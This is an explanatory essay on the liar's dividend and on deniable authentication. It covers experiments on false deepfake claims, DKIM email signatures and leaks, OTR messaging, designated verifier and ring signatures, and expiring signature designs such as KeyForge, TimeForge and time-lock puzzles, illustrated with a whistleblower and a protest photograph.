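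The experiments probably exaggerate some effects and understate others. Participants read the denial right after the scandal, but in real life it may come days later. On the other hand, the politicians were out of office and the scandals were old, while current leaders can repeat a denial many times with the help of friendly media.

The video results are the most relevant to the protest photograph, but also the most dated. Schiff and colleagues collected them in 2021 and 2022, when convincing fake video was still difficult to make. In the first study, 22 per cent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 8 per cent by Study 4, the only one in which a false claim worked against video. Schiff and colleagues cannot say whether the claim worked because of greater awareness, the recent election or a different pool of participants. But people have always known that anyone can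 make up a written story. If they come to think the same of video, the larger gains from false claims against text may be a better guide to what a liar can expect.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) tested video again in early 2024 for *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. They showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, and told them to imagine a claim that the politician had been drunk. Half then read an apology from the politician, and half read a false statement from the politician that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they called the video a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. People who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the clip had been manipulated.

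The gap is large, but part of it may arise because an apology for being drunk at work confirms that it happened. The researchers' analysis attributes only about a sixth of the difference (0.20 of 1.22 points) to people believing that the clip was fake. The experiment shows that a politician caught on video may do better by lying than by apologising, but it had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so it can't show whether lying works better than saying nothing.

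Neither team tested a credential, so these experiments don't show how much a valid signature would reduce the dividend. The fact-check in Study 2 suggests that outside evidence can help, but readers may not understand a credential as well as they understand a journalist's verdict. Zhang (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested provenance information in an online experiment with 595 participants in the US and UK. The information made people doubt deceptive pictures, but it often lowered trust, and people confused the reliability of the provenance record with the truth of the content. LeeYouk describes another experiment in which AI labels made people more inclined to believe false claims if the accompanying picture was human-made.

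### Denials outside the laboratory

Officials were dismissing genuine evidence before AI could fake it well. Schiff and colleagues recount that in 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen "fake photos that date back to 2012". The remark was vague enough to cast doubt on every picture without disproving any. That year Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his insults to women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had authenticated them.

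In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol responded to a leaked recording of his conversation with political allies by claiming that his opponents had generated it with AI. The recording was authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, analysed 105 of the most-liked comments under his statement on X and found that 91.4 per cent distrusted it and only 1.9 per cent accepted it. Many commenters mentioned his reputation or told him to stand by his words. Popular comments on X are not a representative sample of the Sudanese public, but they show that a deepfake claim can fail badly when listeners already distrust the speaker.

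Commenters most often rejected Ardol's claim because they thought AI could not produce the overlapping voices, local slang and private jokes. They may have been right in 2023, but the same denial would be harder to dismiss on those grounds now.

Doubts about whether a video is real can also hurt people in power. According to Schiff and colleagues, an allegation that a video showing Gabon's president in good health was a deepfake helped to provoke a failed military coup. The encyclopaedia entry *Liar's dividend* cites a New York Times article from March 2026, during the war in Iran, about a "proof of life" video that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted amid doubts about what was real.

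### Would deniable provenance restore the old position?

Supporters of deniable records reply that for most of history people spoke and took photographs without signing anything, and liars denied what they had done. They argue that if a credential lapses after a year, or convinces only the person who receives it, the public is left with an ordinary unsigned picture, as it was before credentials existed.

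The reply is right about the signature, but an unsigned picture is no longer worth what it was. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the officer struck the man, and then sees the picture. How far the reader should change their mind depends on how much more likely such a picture is if the event happened than if it didn't:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(picture | event) / P(picture | no event).

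Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a blow was struck, and a 50 per cent chance that somebody would publish a picture of it if it was. When forging such a picture takes skill and time, the chance of one appearing without the event might be 1 in 1,000, so a reader who sees one should be 98 per cent sure that the blow happened. If fakes are so easy to make that the chance is one in five, the reader should be only 22 per cent sure. These numbers are invented, but pictures do become weaker evidence as fakes become easier to make. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which people performed close to chance at telling synthetic faces from real portraits.

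The social context that Gillmor and Stanley appeal to can recover part of the loss. If three unrelated people each published such a picture, the reader in the second case could be about 63 per cent sure. But one forger can produce three pictures from three angles almost as easily as one, so the reader has to know that the sources are independent, which again raises the question of who took the pictures.

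Photographers cannot regain their old anonymity either. A protester with a film camera in 1990 left no record of where they had stood, but protesters today carry phones that connect to nearby masts, and they walk past security cameras. Leaving the signature off a photo removes only one of the ways to identify them.

The reply is partly right. People used to choose which of their acts would carry lasting proof, signing contracts and wills but not conversations or snapshots. A phone that signs every picture by default takes away that choice. This supports letting people decide when to sign, but it doesn't show that signatures should weaken after people have chosen to make them.

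### Private persons and officials

The photographer wants to be able to deny taking the picture, while the officer wants to be able to deny that the event happened. A credential that showed only that the picture came from a genuine camera would protect the photographer without helping the officer. A signature that stopped proving anything after two years would help both, and it would help the officer more if his lawyers could delay the trial until it expired.

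The police have other sources of evidence, so they may identify the photographer without a signature. The man on the ground may have only the picture, so weakening it as proof hurts him far more than it hurts the police.

Officials also have a larger audience. A minister's denial can reach millions within an hour, while few would notice if an unknown plant employee truthfully denied writing a statement forged in their name. Chesney and Citron warn that when the public stops trusting evidence, those whose opinions are most prominent gain power. An employee with good evidence can challenge a well-known company, but if the public doesn't trust that evidence, the company's reputation may decide the matter.

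These differences favour a rule that lets private people hide that they made a record but keeps the acts of officials provable. However, it is hard to decide whose acts are official. Ardol's recording captured a private conversation about public affairs. The managers of the chemical plant hold no public office, yet their decisions affect everyone who lives nearby. A phone also has no way to detect whether the person being recorded is an official or a private person.

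An institution can at least require lasting proof of origin for recordings made on its own equipment. A police force could sign all its body-camera footage with its own key and keep the proof valid for as long as anyone might need to bring a complaint. The footage would then be evidence against an officer who falsely denied hitting someone, but it might also show who photographed the incident.

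## Authentication that convinces only the intended recipient

A police force that signs its footage wants anyone to be able to check it, but a source often wants to convince one person without giving anyone else proof. Suppose the plant employee films a leaking valve and sends the video to a newspaper editor they have met. The editor needs to know that the video came from this employee, because a stranger could have faked it. If the plant's managers ever get hold of the newspaper's files, the employee doesn't want them to have proof of who sent the video.

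### A code that either side could have written

The shared-key code that the protest photographer could send to a journalist is called a message authentication code, or MAC. The employee computes this short tag with a hash function that takes a key as well as a file, where k is the secret key they share with the editor:

tag = MAC(k, video).

The editor knows who made a matching tag, while a judge can conclude only that one of the two did.

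The editor can be fooled if anyone else has k. If an IT contractor installed the key, the contractor could send a fake video in the employee's name. If the editor gave 50 sources the same key, any of them could impersonate the others. Some of this risk comes with deniability. *HDKEM* (Shakib, Hafeez and Munir, 2026) explains that a record proves nothing against the sender only if the recipient could have fabricated it, so the recipient must hold a key that can make records that pass the check. With a MAC, anyone else who has the key can make them too.

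### Off-the-record messaging

The employee and the editor also have to agree on k without leaving proof that they did. If the employee signs a message proposing the key, the signature is evidence of contact.

*Off-the-Record Communication, or, Why Not To Use PGP* (Borisov, Goldberg and Brewer, 2004) proposed a way to make instant messaging more like a private conversation, after which the only evidence of what was said is the other person's word. PGP, a widely used email encryption program, encrypts messages to a long-lasting key and signs them, so a thief who steals the recipient's private key can read years of old messages and prove who wrote them.

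Their protocol, OTR, creates short-lived keys with a method called Diffie-Hellman key agreement. In an example with unrealistically small numbers, both sides know the prime 23 and the base 5. The employee secretly picks 6 and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The editor secretly picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. The employee then computes 19⁶ and the editor computes 8¹⁵, and both get a remainder of 2. An eavesdropper who sees 8 and 19 could work out the 2, but this is infeasible when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

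The employee signs only the 8, to show the editor whose number it is, and neither of them signs any messages. They use the shared result to make encryption and MAC keys, which they replace often. They delete the old encryption keys so that anyone who later steals their keys cannot read earlier messages.

OTR also makes forgery easy for people outside the conversation. Its encryption lets anyone who guesses a message's wording change it to other wording of the same length without the key. The software also publishes each MAC key after it is no longer in use, so anyone could have made the old tags.

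The signed numbers remain a weakness because they can show that the employee used the system. This is one reason Fischlin and Mazaheri find that OTR falls short of the strongest definitions of deniability. OTR also needs both sides to exchange numbers before the first message, which is awkward for a source who wants to send one video to a tip line and have no further contact.

### "The employee signed this, or I am the editor"

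A designated verifier signature needs no prior exchange. In *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications*, Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo (1996) suggested that Alice should prove to Bob that "either θ is true, or I am Bob" instead of proving the statement θ directly. Bob knows that he didn't make the proof, so he believes θ. Anyone he shows the proof to has no reason to believe θ, because Bob could have made the proof himself by proving that he is Bob.

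The employee can build such a proof from a standard way of showing that one knows a private key x without revealing it. The public key is Y = x·G, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, and nobody can feasibly work back from Y to x. The prover picks a random number r and sends A = r·G. The verifier replies with a random challenge c, and the prover answers with z = r + c·x. The verifier accepts if

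z·G = A + c·Y.

A cheat who knows c in advance can pass the check without x by picking z first and computing A = z·G − c·Y. A proof is convincing only because the prover has to send A before learning c.

The employee combines two such proofs, one for the employee's own key and one for the newsroom's, and a hash H sets the total of the two challenges:

c₁ + c₂ = H(video, A₁, A₂).

The employee chooses c₂ in advance and fakes the newsroom's half. The hash then fixes c₁, which the employee could not have known when choosing A₁, so the employee's half must be real. The newsroom could instead fake the employee's half and complete its own with its private key. Both methods produce any given proof with exactly the same probability, so even someone with unlimited computing power could not tell which was used.

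*Deniability for Signed Credentials* (Bertram and Lehmann, 2026) adapts this idea to existing signatures, for use in the EU's planned digital identity wallets. German consumer and data protection groups had criticised the wallets because a shop or bank would receive a signed proof of a customer's identity that it could resell. Instead of sending the government's signature, the wallet proves that it has either a valid signature or the bank's private key. The proof adds about 195 bytes.

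The wallets use the ECDSA signature method, which C2PA also allows, so the same conversion should work for a video that a phone has already signed. The employee would send the converted proof and withhold the phone's signature. However, the editor would still need the phone's certificate to check the proof, and a thief might ask how the newsroom got it. Two newsrooms that received conversions of the same signature could also find a matching value in both.

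### Hiding in a ring

The employee may not want even the editor to know their name. *How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) introduced ring signatures, which show that one member of a group signed a message without revealing which one. The paper's example is a cabinet member who leaks a story about the prime minister.

Suppose the plant has given its 200 workers keys for signing inspection reports. Each public key provides a function g that anyone can compute forwards but only the key's owner can compute backwards. For three workers, a valid signature is a set of values x₁, x₂, x₃ and v for which

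E(y₃ ⊕ E(y₂ ⊕ E(y₁ ⊕ v))) = v, where yᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ).

E is an encryption function whose key is the hash of the message, and ⊕ reversibly combines two strings of bits. If the employee is worker 2, they choose v, x₁ and x₃ at random and compute y₁ from x₁ and y₃ from x₃. They then find the only value of y₂ that satisfies the equation and use their private key to compute x₂ from it. All three x values look equally random, so a reader who checks the equation has a one-in-three chance of guessing the signer.

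The other workers don't have to agree or even know. With all 200 of them in the ring and ordinary RSA keys, the signature is about 100 kilobytes, far smaller than a video. Unlike a designated verifier signature, it can also convince third parties, so the editor can publish it and readers can check that somebody at the plant signed.

A ring protects the employee less when managers can rule people out. If only four workers had access to the valve that night, a guess has a one in four chance of being right. Damgård, Haagh and colleagues note in *Stronger Security and Constructions of Multi-Designated Verifier Signatures* that a person who already trusts all but one colleague would learn from a ring signature that this colleague was the source. A designated verifier signature would not reveal this, because the recipients could have made it.

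A ring signature whose ring contains only the employee and the newsroom works as a designated verifier signature. Naor's *Deniable Ring Authentication* combines the two ideas differently, so that the editor learns only that someone in the group sent the message and can't prove even that to others.

### From the source to the newsroom

With a designated verifier signature, the whole exchange would go like this:

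1. The newsroom publishes a public key and keeps the private key.
2. When they meet, the employee gives the editor a public key of their own.
3. The employee films the valve, removes the phone's Content Credential and other metadata, and makes the either-or proof for the cleaned video.
4. The employee sends the video and proof through an encrypted and anonymous channel.
5. The editor checks the proof. The newsroom didn't make it and has kept its private key safe, so the video must come from the employee.

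A year later, a thief working for the plant copies the newsroom's files, including its private key. The thief can confirm that the proof is valid but not who made it. The thief could also use the stolen key to make an equally valid proof for any other worker whose public key they have.

The thief may still learn something. Jakobsson and colleagues assume that an outsider suspects the recipient of forging the proof, since an outsider who trusted the recipient could simply take their word. But the plant's managers may well think that a newspaper would not fill its private archive with forgeries. They would then believe the file, though they could not use the proof to persuade anyone who distrusted the newspaper. An editor's note that reads "met valve source, night shift" would do more damage than the proof. Bertram and Lehmann describe the same limit for banks, which copy customers' details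 into their own audited records and can rely on those instead of the proof.

The newsroom could make its archive less revealing by generating a decoy proof for each of the other 199 workers whenever a real one arrives, so the thief would find 200 valid proofs. But the decoys might lead the managers to suspect innocent people. The decoys would also work only if the newsroom kept no record of which proof was real.

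Older schemes do not always preserve deniability if the employee sends the video to three newspapers. Damgård and colleagues consider a whistleblower who writes to three reporters using a scheme in which all three must cooperate to forge a signature. If one of them was undercover and unreachable at the time, the other two could not have forged it, so it must be genuine. Their scheme lets any subset of the reporters forge a signature that convinces outsiders. But the third reporter must still be able to recognise it as a forgery, or the other two could fool her. An official who obtained the signature from two reporters, kept them from contacting the third and then forced her to hand over her key could therefore check whether the signature was real.

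### What the editor can tell readers

The editor can print "we know who filmed this and have confirmed that the video came from them". Readers have to trust the newspaper, as they do when it cites an anonymous source. Printing the proof would not give them any more evidence, because the newspaper could have made the proof itself.

The newspaper could try to include its readers as intended recipients. If they all shared one private key, any of them could forge a video from the employee, so no reader would have a reason to believe that any such video was real. Giving each reader a separate key could stop readers from fooling one another, but Damgård and colleagues prove that such a signature must contain at least one bit per recipient. For 10 million readers that is at least 1.25 megabytes, which a newspaper could manage. The main obstacle is that the plant's managers, from whom the source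 is hiding, can register as readers too, so any evidence that convinces the whole public also convinces them.

This method is therefore a poor fit for the protest photograph. The photographer could persuade an editor without leaving proof that would convince others, but the officer could still tell everyone else that the picture was fake.

### A moderator who can check

Some messages need to be verifiable by one person besides the recipient. If the editor receives threats through an encrypted messaging service, a moderator has to know who sent them before closing an account, but the service can't read the messages. If the service knows which two accounts are communicating, it can keep a commitment to each encrypted message and check that commitment if the recipient reports the message. This method doesn't work if the service hides who is talking to whom, even from itself.

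*Asymmetric Message Franking* (Tyagi, Grubbs and colleagues, 2019) solved this with a variant of designated verifier signatures. The sender creates a signature the moderator can check and a proof, meant only for the recipient, that the moderator will accept it. This prevents recipients from framing someone for a message that person didn't send, and prevents senders from getting the recipient's software to accept a message whose signature the moderator would later reject.

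A leaked message should prove nothing to anyone else, even if keys leak as well. Tyagi and colleagues therefore require three kinds of forgery to be possible. Anyone can make a fake that fools people who have only public keys. Someone with the recipient's private key can make a fake that fools others who have that key, and the same holds for the moderator's private key. Their signatures are smaller than 500 bytes and take less than 10 milliseconds to process, and they tested the design on Twitter's private messages.

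A press council could take the moderator's role for the valve video. If the plant accused the newspaper of inventing its source, the council could check the signature and announce the result without publishing a name. But the council would then know who the employee is, so the plant's lawyers could ask a court to make it disclose the name.

*Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to AI text. The software has the model regenerate each short block of text until the block's hash matches the next bit of a designated verifier signature. Only chosen detectors can find the mark, and because together they could have produced a similar text themselves, they can't prove to others that the model wrote it. A plant employee whose statement carried such a mark could deny using AI even if a detector's key leaked. By contrast,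 anyone can pass on the signed results under the European Code. However, the paper also offers an option that lets the provider publicly claim a text as its model's output, which could end the employee's deniability.

### Recipients who don't know their own key

Everything so far depends on the recipient's ability to forge. A dishonest recipient can try to give up that ability and show the outsider that they have done so.

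Suppose the plant's lawyers set up a fake tip line. The lawyers and an independent expert each generate half of its private key, so neither can forge a proof alone. When the employee sends a video, the expert is convinced the proof is genuine because they know they didn't help forge it. Jakobsson and colleagues described this trick in 1996 and suggested requiring the recipient to first prove knowledge of their private key.

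Fiedler and Langrehr (2025) point out in *On Deniable Authentication against Malicious Verifiers* that a person can easily have a working public key without its private key, for example by copying one from a website. Their definition of deniability therefore lets the forger use only what the dishonest recipient actually has, including anything the recipient got from others. By this standard, the handshakes that start a conversation on the messaging app Signal are not deniable, because the mathematical assumption behind earlier proofs is false.

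They also found that the problem extends beyond Signal. Their proof assumes that programmers can scramble a program so that it still runs but hides its inner workings. A dishonest recipient could then get a scrambled program that outputs a valid public key and conceals the private one. The sender has deniability only if the recipient can still forge signatures without seeing the private key. But a stranger could build a similar program around an honest newsroom's public key. Because the scrambling hides the difference, the stranger could use the same method to forge signatures that the newsroom would accept. A designated verifier signature that anyone can check therefore can't be both unforgeable and deniable against every dishonest recipient.

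Fiedler and Langrehr found a scheme in which each recipient publishes a zero-knowledge proof that they know their private key. It works if the hash function behaves like a perfectly random one, but with any real hash function, their own attack applies in principle. They suggest that recipients could instead prove knowledge of the key in a live exchange, which is difficult when people are offline. They consider it more promising to let only the recipient check signatures.

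Both approaches make registering a key more demanding. Bertram and Lehmann think a certificate authority could confirm that a bank or newsroom has its private key when it registers. Fleischhacker and Rito (2025), in *Guaranteeing a Dishonest Party's Knowledge*, require more strictly that anyone who completes registration be able to recover a valid private key from their own side of the procedure. They list attacks that destroy deniability when someone registers a key and can convincingly claim not to know its private half. They call the procedure resource-intensive but not necessarily impractical, and show how to spread the work. A key copied from a newsroom's website is therefore not enough for a source, because it doesn't prove that the newsroom knows the private key or that no outsider shares it.

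### When somebody forces the sender to reveal secrets

Instead of going to the newsroom, a manager might make the employee unlock their phone. If the employee had used deniable encryption, they could hand over a false key.

The simplest version uses a random key as long as the message. The sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds the key to the message letter by letter, starting again from 0 after 25.

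| | Message | Key | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | LEAK | 7, 19, 3, 22 | SXDG |
| False | FINE | 13, 15, 16, 2 | SXDG |

The employee sent SXDG to mean LEAK. Under pressure, they subtract FINE from SXDG and present the result as the key. The encrypted message is consistent with either key. The trick fails if the editor gives up the real key or the manager already has the video. More advanced systems let a sender encrypt with the recipient's public key and later reveal false random numbers that make the same encrypted message appear to contain different text.

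A manager might also force the employee to sign a statement that the valve is sound. Fraser, Garms and Quaglia designed signatures for this situation in *On the Incoercibility of Digital Signatures*. The employee can make a fake signature that passes the public check, but a trusted authority, the authenticator, can tell that it is fake. The signature hides a warning to the authenticator using deniable encryption, so the employee can hand over a private key and a record of every random number and still appear to have obeyed. The strongest version of the scheme works even if the manager chooses the random numbers.

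Until the authenticator reveals that a signature was forced, the public sees a valid signature on a false statement. An official who willingly signed an unlawful order could also claim to have been forced, and only the authenticator could refute it. Incoercible signatures therefore protect a person from having to sign, but Fraser and colleagues accept that these signatures don't let a person disown one that has been published.

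### What each design takes for granted

| Design | What it assumes about keys | What it assumes about the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| MAC | The two sides agreed on a secret key without signing anything | Has kept the key from everyone else; may betray the sender |
| OTR | Each side has checked the other's long-term signing key | Has deleted old encryption keys; may keep a copy of the chat |
| Designated verifier signature | The recipient has shown that they know their private key | May betray the sender, but hasn't shared control of the key with an outsider |
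| Ring signature | A reliable list of the members' public keys exists | Nothing, since the recipient may publish the signature |
| Asymmetric message franking | The sender, recipient and moderator all have registered keys | May lie in a report, but the moderator must be honest |
| Deniable encryption | Sender and recipient share a secret key, or the recipient has a public key | Doesn't reveal the real message or key |
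| Incoercible signature | The authenticator has a public key that signers trust | Anyone may check the signature, but the authenticator must act on a warning |

Most of these designs protect against someone who sees the record only afterwards. *Composability and On-Line Deniability* (2009) deals with the harder case of an outsider who takes part during the exchange, such as a manager who sits beside the editor and dictates each question. Signatures that anyone can forge after a set time avoid the problem of dishonest recipients, because the sender's deniability no longer depends on what the recipient knows. A judge might still not believe a denial based on any of these designs.

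## Signatures that stop being proof after a set time

Researchers first developed expiring signatures for email. Mail servers have signed messages for nearly two decades to stop spam, but those signatures have also given strangers lasting proof of private correspondence. Few of the people writing the messages knew about this or asked for it.

### How an anti-spam tool came to authenticate leaks

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) stops spammers from sending mail in other people's names. The sender's provider, such as Google, signs each outgoing message with its own private key. The recipient's mail server looks up the matching public key in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory, and checks the signature. This usually takes seconds. The spam filter then has no further use for the signature, but it stays in the recipient's mailbox with the message. By 2015, 83 per cent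 of the mail arriving at Gmail had a DKIM signature, according to Arun, Bonneau and Clark's *Short-lived zero-knowledge proofs and signatures*.

In 2016 WikiLeaks published emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Anyone could check the DKIM signatures against Google's public key, so readers did not have to rely on the unnamed source of the stolen archive. DKIM confirmed some messages that Democratic Party officials had disowned. The Associated Press later released its own checking tool. Bloomberg News (2025) vetted thousands of emails to and from the financier Jeffrey Epstein using cryptographic analysis, metadata and outside sources, and strongly authenticated a portion of them. For ordinary email, cryptographic analysis generally means checking DKIM signatures.

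*KeyForge* argues that signatures make stolen mail easier to sell, publish or use for extortion, because the thief can stay anonymous and still be believed. Thieves would probably want a politician's mailbox even without that incentive, but signatures may matter more for private people, whose stolen messages no journalist would spend weeks verifying by other means.

Early DKIM signatures did not last as long as proof. Beck, Choudhuri and colleagues note in *Time-Deniable Signatures* that many providers began with weak keys and some of DKIM's designers proposed keys of about 600 bits to balance the risks and benefits. Providers later moved to longer keys to prevent forgery. This also made old signatures much harder to deny, and customers of the popular services cannot opt out.

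### Publishing the old keys

In 2020 the cryptographer Matthew Green, who co-wrote *KeyForge*, asked Google to replace its DKIM keys every few weeks and publish the old private keys. Anyone could then sign a message that seemed to come from any Google account at the time the key was in use, so a signature on a stolen message would no longer prove the message was genuine. Green told people who valued DKIM for exposing politicians that it also rewards crimes against everyone else, and that people who want lasting proof can sign their messages deliberately. His argument works well for private people but less well for officials, because an official who may later want to lie has no reason to sign.

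Replacing keys without publishing the old private keys achieves little, because other people keep copies of the public keys. ZK Email, a group that builds tools for proving facts about emails, describes a public collection of about a million such keys in *The DKIM Public Key Archive* (2024). The group gathered them by trying about 4,500 common key names on a million websites' domains, for about $360 in computing costs.

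It can also reconstruct some public keys that providers have deleted, using two old emails signed with the same key. If n is the provider's public key, e is a known number (usually 65,537), m is the signed hash and s is the signature, then sᵉ − m is a multiple of n. Two emails give two multiples, and their greatest common divisor is n, sometimes with a small extra factor that is easy to remove. For example, with e = 3 and unrealistically small numbers, a signature of 29 on the hash 2 gives 29³ − 2 = 24,387, and a signature of 14 on the hash 5 gives 14³ − 5 = 2,739. Their greatest common divisor is 33, which is the key.

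This method recovers only public keys, so it lets people check old emails but not forge them. A provider that wants its old signatures to stop being proof has to release the private key.

Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the DKIM standard, discussed publishing DKIM private keys in August 2020. In the IETF mailing-list thread *DKIM key rotation best practice*, Dave Crocker said that DKIM was meant for data in transit, not data at rest. Long (2020) described publishing a private key as "basically a mechanism for plausible deniability", and Stephen Farrell wanted to see the practice well defined and used. People who run their own mail servers can already do this with dkim-rotate, a tool that diziet (2023) released for the purpose in *DKIM*.

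The IETF is now drafting a successor, DKIM2. The August draft, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), recommends that mail servers reject signatures more than 14 days old. This prevents spammers from resending old mail, but it doesn't make the signatures deniable, because a journalist can ignore the rule and check an old signature anyway. Private key management is outside the draft's scope, and the security considerations section is still blank.

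DKIM2 signatures also cover the addresses the sending server used for delivery, so a leaked message could prove which mailbox the server sent it to as well as what it contained. The draft is still changing, and Clayton and colleagues issued version 09 on 1 November.

### KeyForge: a new key every fifteen minutes

Publishing keys every few weeks leaves recent mail exposed, but replacing them every few minutes through DNS isn't practical because administrators often change the entries by hand and other servers keep old copies. KeyForge, a design Green developed with Michael Specter and Sunoo Park, uses one public key for two years and divides that time into 15-minute periods, each with its own private key.

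The signatures are called hierarchical because their keys form a tree. Anyone who has the private key for a month can compute the keys for its days, and anyone who has a day's key can compute the keys for its 96 periods. Nobody can compute a month's key from a day's key, or a day's key from a period's key, so publishing the key for 13 May reveals nothing about the key for 14 May.

Suppose a server sends an email at 10:07 on 14 May 2026.

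1. The server adds 15 minutes, to allow for delivery, and signs the email with the key for the period containing 10:22, which runs from 10:15 to 10:30.
2. The recipient's server checks the signature against the two-year public key and accepts the email if that period has not ended.
3. At 10:35 the sender's server publishes the private key for that period. The extra five minutes allow for clocks that disagree.

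From 10:35 anyone can forge an email from any account at that provider with the same date and period. The tree also keeps the published list short. If it started on 1 January, the server needs to have published only 59 keys by then (four month keys, 13 day keys and 42 period keys), compared with 12,810 without the tree.

The choice of 15 minutes rests partly on delivery times in the stolen Podesta emails, a convenient sample of real mail. Of the 48,246 messages with usable delivery times, 47,349 (about 98 per cent) took less than 12 minutes. Slow deliveries would need special handling.

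KeyForge reports using 42 per cent less bandwidth per message than DKIM with RSA-2048, the usual signature method. But the paper lists signatures of 98 and 160 bytes for its two versions, against 256 for RSA, which is a saving of 62 or 38 per cent. Expiry therefore doesn't require larger emails. Signing is faster than with RSA. Checking takes about twice as long in one version and more than ten times as long in the other, but still only a few milliseconds.

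KeyForge protects people against a thief who copies a mailbox after the signing keys are published. An intruder who is reading the mailbox live can still prove to others that a new message is genuine before its key expires. KeyForge+, an extended version, lets any user ask a sending server for a forged email addressed only to that user. The intruder could have requested the message they are showing, so it isn't proof of what the sender wrote. KeyForge+ adds traffic and complexity, and Specter, Park and Green consider the simpler version more realistic.

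Both versions depend on the provider to keep publishing keys. If it stops, its customers' later emails have lasting signatures again, and the customers can't publish the keys themselves.

### TimeForge: "the sender signed, or the time has passed"

TimeForge, the second design in *KeyForge*, removes that duty by relying on a public timekeeper. The timekeeper regularly issues a signed statement of the current time, and nobody else can produce one in advance. The sender signs the email but doesn't send the signature. Instead, the sender attaches a zero-knowledge proof of this claim:

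"I know a valid signature by the sender on message M, or I know a timekeeper's statement for time t + Δ or later."

Here t is when the sender sent the email and Δ is the delay before the proof expires. The proof resembles the designated verifier proof that the plant employee could send to an editor, with a future time-stamp from the timekeeper in place of the editor's private key. Before t + Δ nobody has that time-stamp, so a recipient who sees the proof knows the sender signed. Afterwards the time-stamp is public, and anyone can build an identical-looking proof for any message.

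The signer has nothing more to do after sending, but somebody has to run the timekeeper. Arun and colleagues point out that if the timekeeper loses its private key, every signature that hasn't expired becomes permanent, and anyone who secretly steals the key can forge signatures at once. Each proof is 841 bytes and takes about 25 milliseconds to make, which is slow for a server that handles millions of emails a day.

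### Forgery by slow computation

Two later designs rely on a calculation that takes a long time no matter how many computers someone uses, so they need neither published keys nor a timekeeper.

The calculation repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. Each step needs the previous result, so extra computers don't speed it up. But a person who knows the two prime numbers that multiply to make N can take a shortcut.

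Take N = 33 = 3 × 11. Squaring 2 ten times modulo 33 gives 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16. This is the same as raising 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Someone who knows the factors can divide 1,024 by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, keep the remainder 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16 directly. When N has 2,048 bits and there are trillions of squarings, this shortcut takes milliseconds, while doing the squarings one by one takes days or years.

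Beck and colleagues put a key inside every signature, locked by a puzzle that takes time to solve. Whoever solves the puzzle can use the key to forge the signer's signature on any message with the same date or an earlier one, but not a later one. Solving the puzzle in one December signature would unlock every earlier date, so only the first forger has to wait. A forged signature also contains its own locked key, and nobody can tell it from an original without proof of when each appeared.

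These signatures are large. The smaller version in Beck and colleagues' tests was 77,424 bytes and took about half a second to produce. The average email in the Podesta archive was 98 kilobytes, so adding the signature would nearly double its size. A three-megabyte photograph would grow by less than 3 per cent.

Arun and colleagues' short-lived signatures are much smaller. The signer hashes the message together with a beacon, a random value that a public service has just released and nobody could have predicted. The US standards agency NIST publishes one every minute. The signer then uses the secret factors to find the result of the long squaring. The signature is that result and a short proof that it is correct. A forger can get exactly the same result by doing the squaring.

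If the squaring takes at least an hour, nobody has had time to forge a signature that the verifier sees 20 minutes after the beacon came out, but somebody might have if the verifier sees it two days later. The method adds 272 bytes and about 10 milliseconds. In this version each forged message needs its own long calculation, but another version lets a forger reuse one calculation for every message under the same beacon and signer.

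Neither design has an exact expiry date, because computers differ in speed. Beck and colleagues measured about 5.9 million squarings a second on their own machine and cite research suggesting that a custom chip could do about 268 million. A puzzle that takes that chip 30 days would take their machine about 1,370 days, or nearly four years. During that time, the signer's denial depends on the possibility that somebody with special hardware forged the message. Beck and colleagues argue that the existence of a forging method is enough to cast doubt, even if nobody ever runs it. That is correct as cryptography, but an investigator may still doubt that anyone would have gone to the trouble.

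| Design | Who can forge | When | What the signer must do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing old DKIM keys | Anyone | After the provider releases the key, perhaps some weeks later | Replace keys and publish the old ones |
| KeyForge | Anyone | About 20 to 35 minutes after sending | Keep publishing expired keys |
| TimeForge | Anyone | After the chosen delay | Nothing, but the timekeeper must keep working |
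| Time-deniable signature | Anyone who has unlocked a signature with the same or a later date | After the squaring, which takes longer on slower machines | Nothing |
| Short-lived signature | Anyone who does the squaring | After the squaring, which takes longer on slower machines | Nothing |

### How a time-stamp defeats expiry

Suppose the photographer's phone signs the protest picture on 14 May with a signature that becomes forgeable on 13 June, 30 days later. The police can keep the proof alive in four steps:

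1. On 15 May they download the picture and compute a hash of the file, including the signature.
2. They get a time-stamp for the hash.
3. On 13 June the signature expires, and anyone can now make one like it.
4. At the trial in 2030 they produce the file and the time-stamp.

The time-stamp shows that the signature existed on 15 May, when only the phone could have made it. In general, if Tₛ is the time of the stamp and Tₑ is the earliest time at which anyone else could have forged the signature, then a stamp with

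Tₛ < Tₑ

turns an expiring signature into a permanent one. Arun and colleagues say that their own scheme, KeyForge, TimeForge and ordinary key replacement all share this limitation. Beck and colleagues think it is probably inherent in any design of the kind. A signature has to convince people on the first day, and a time-stamp preserves what anyone could have concluded on that day.

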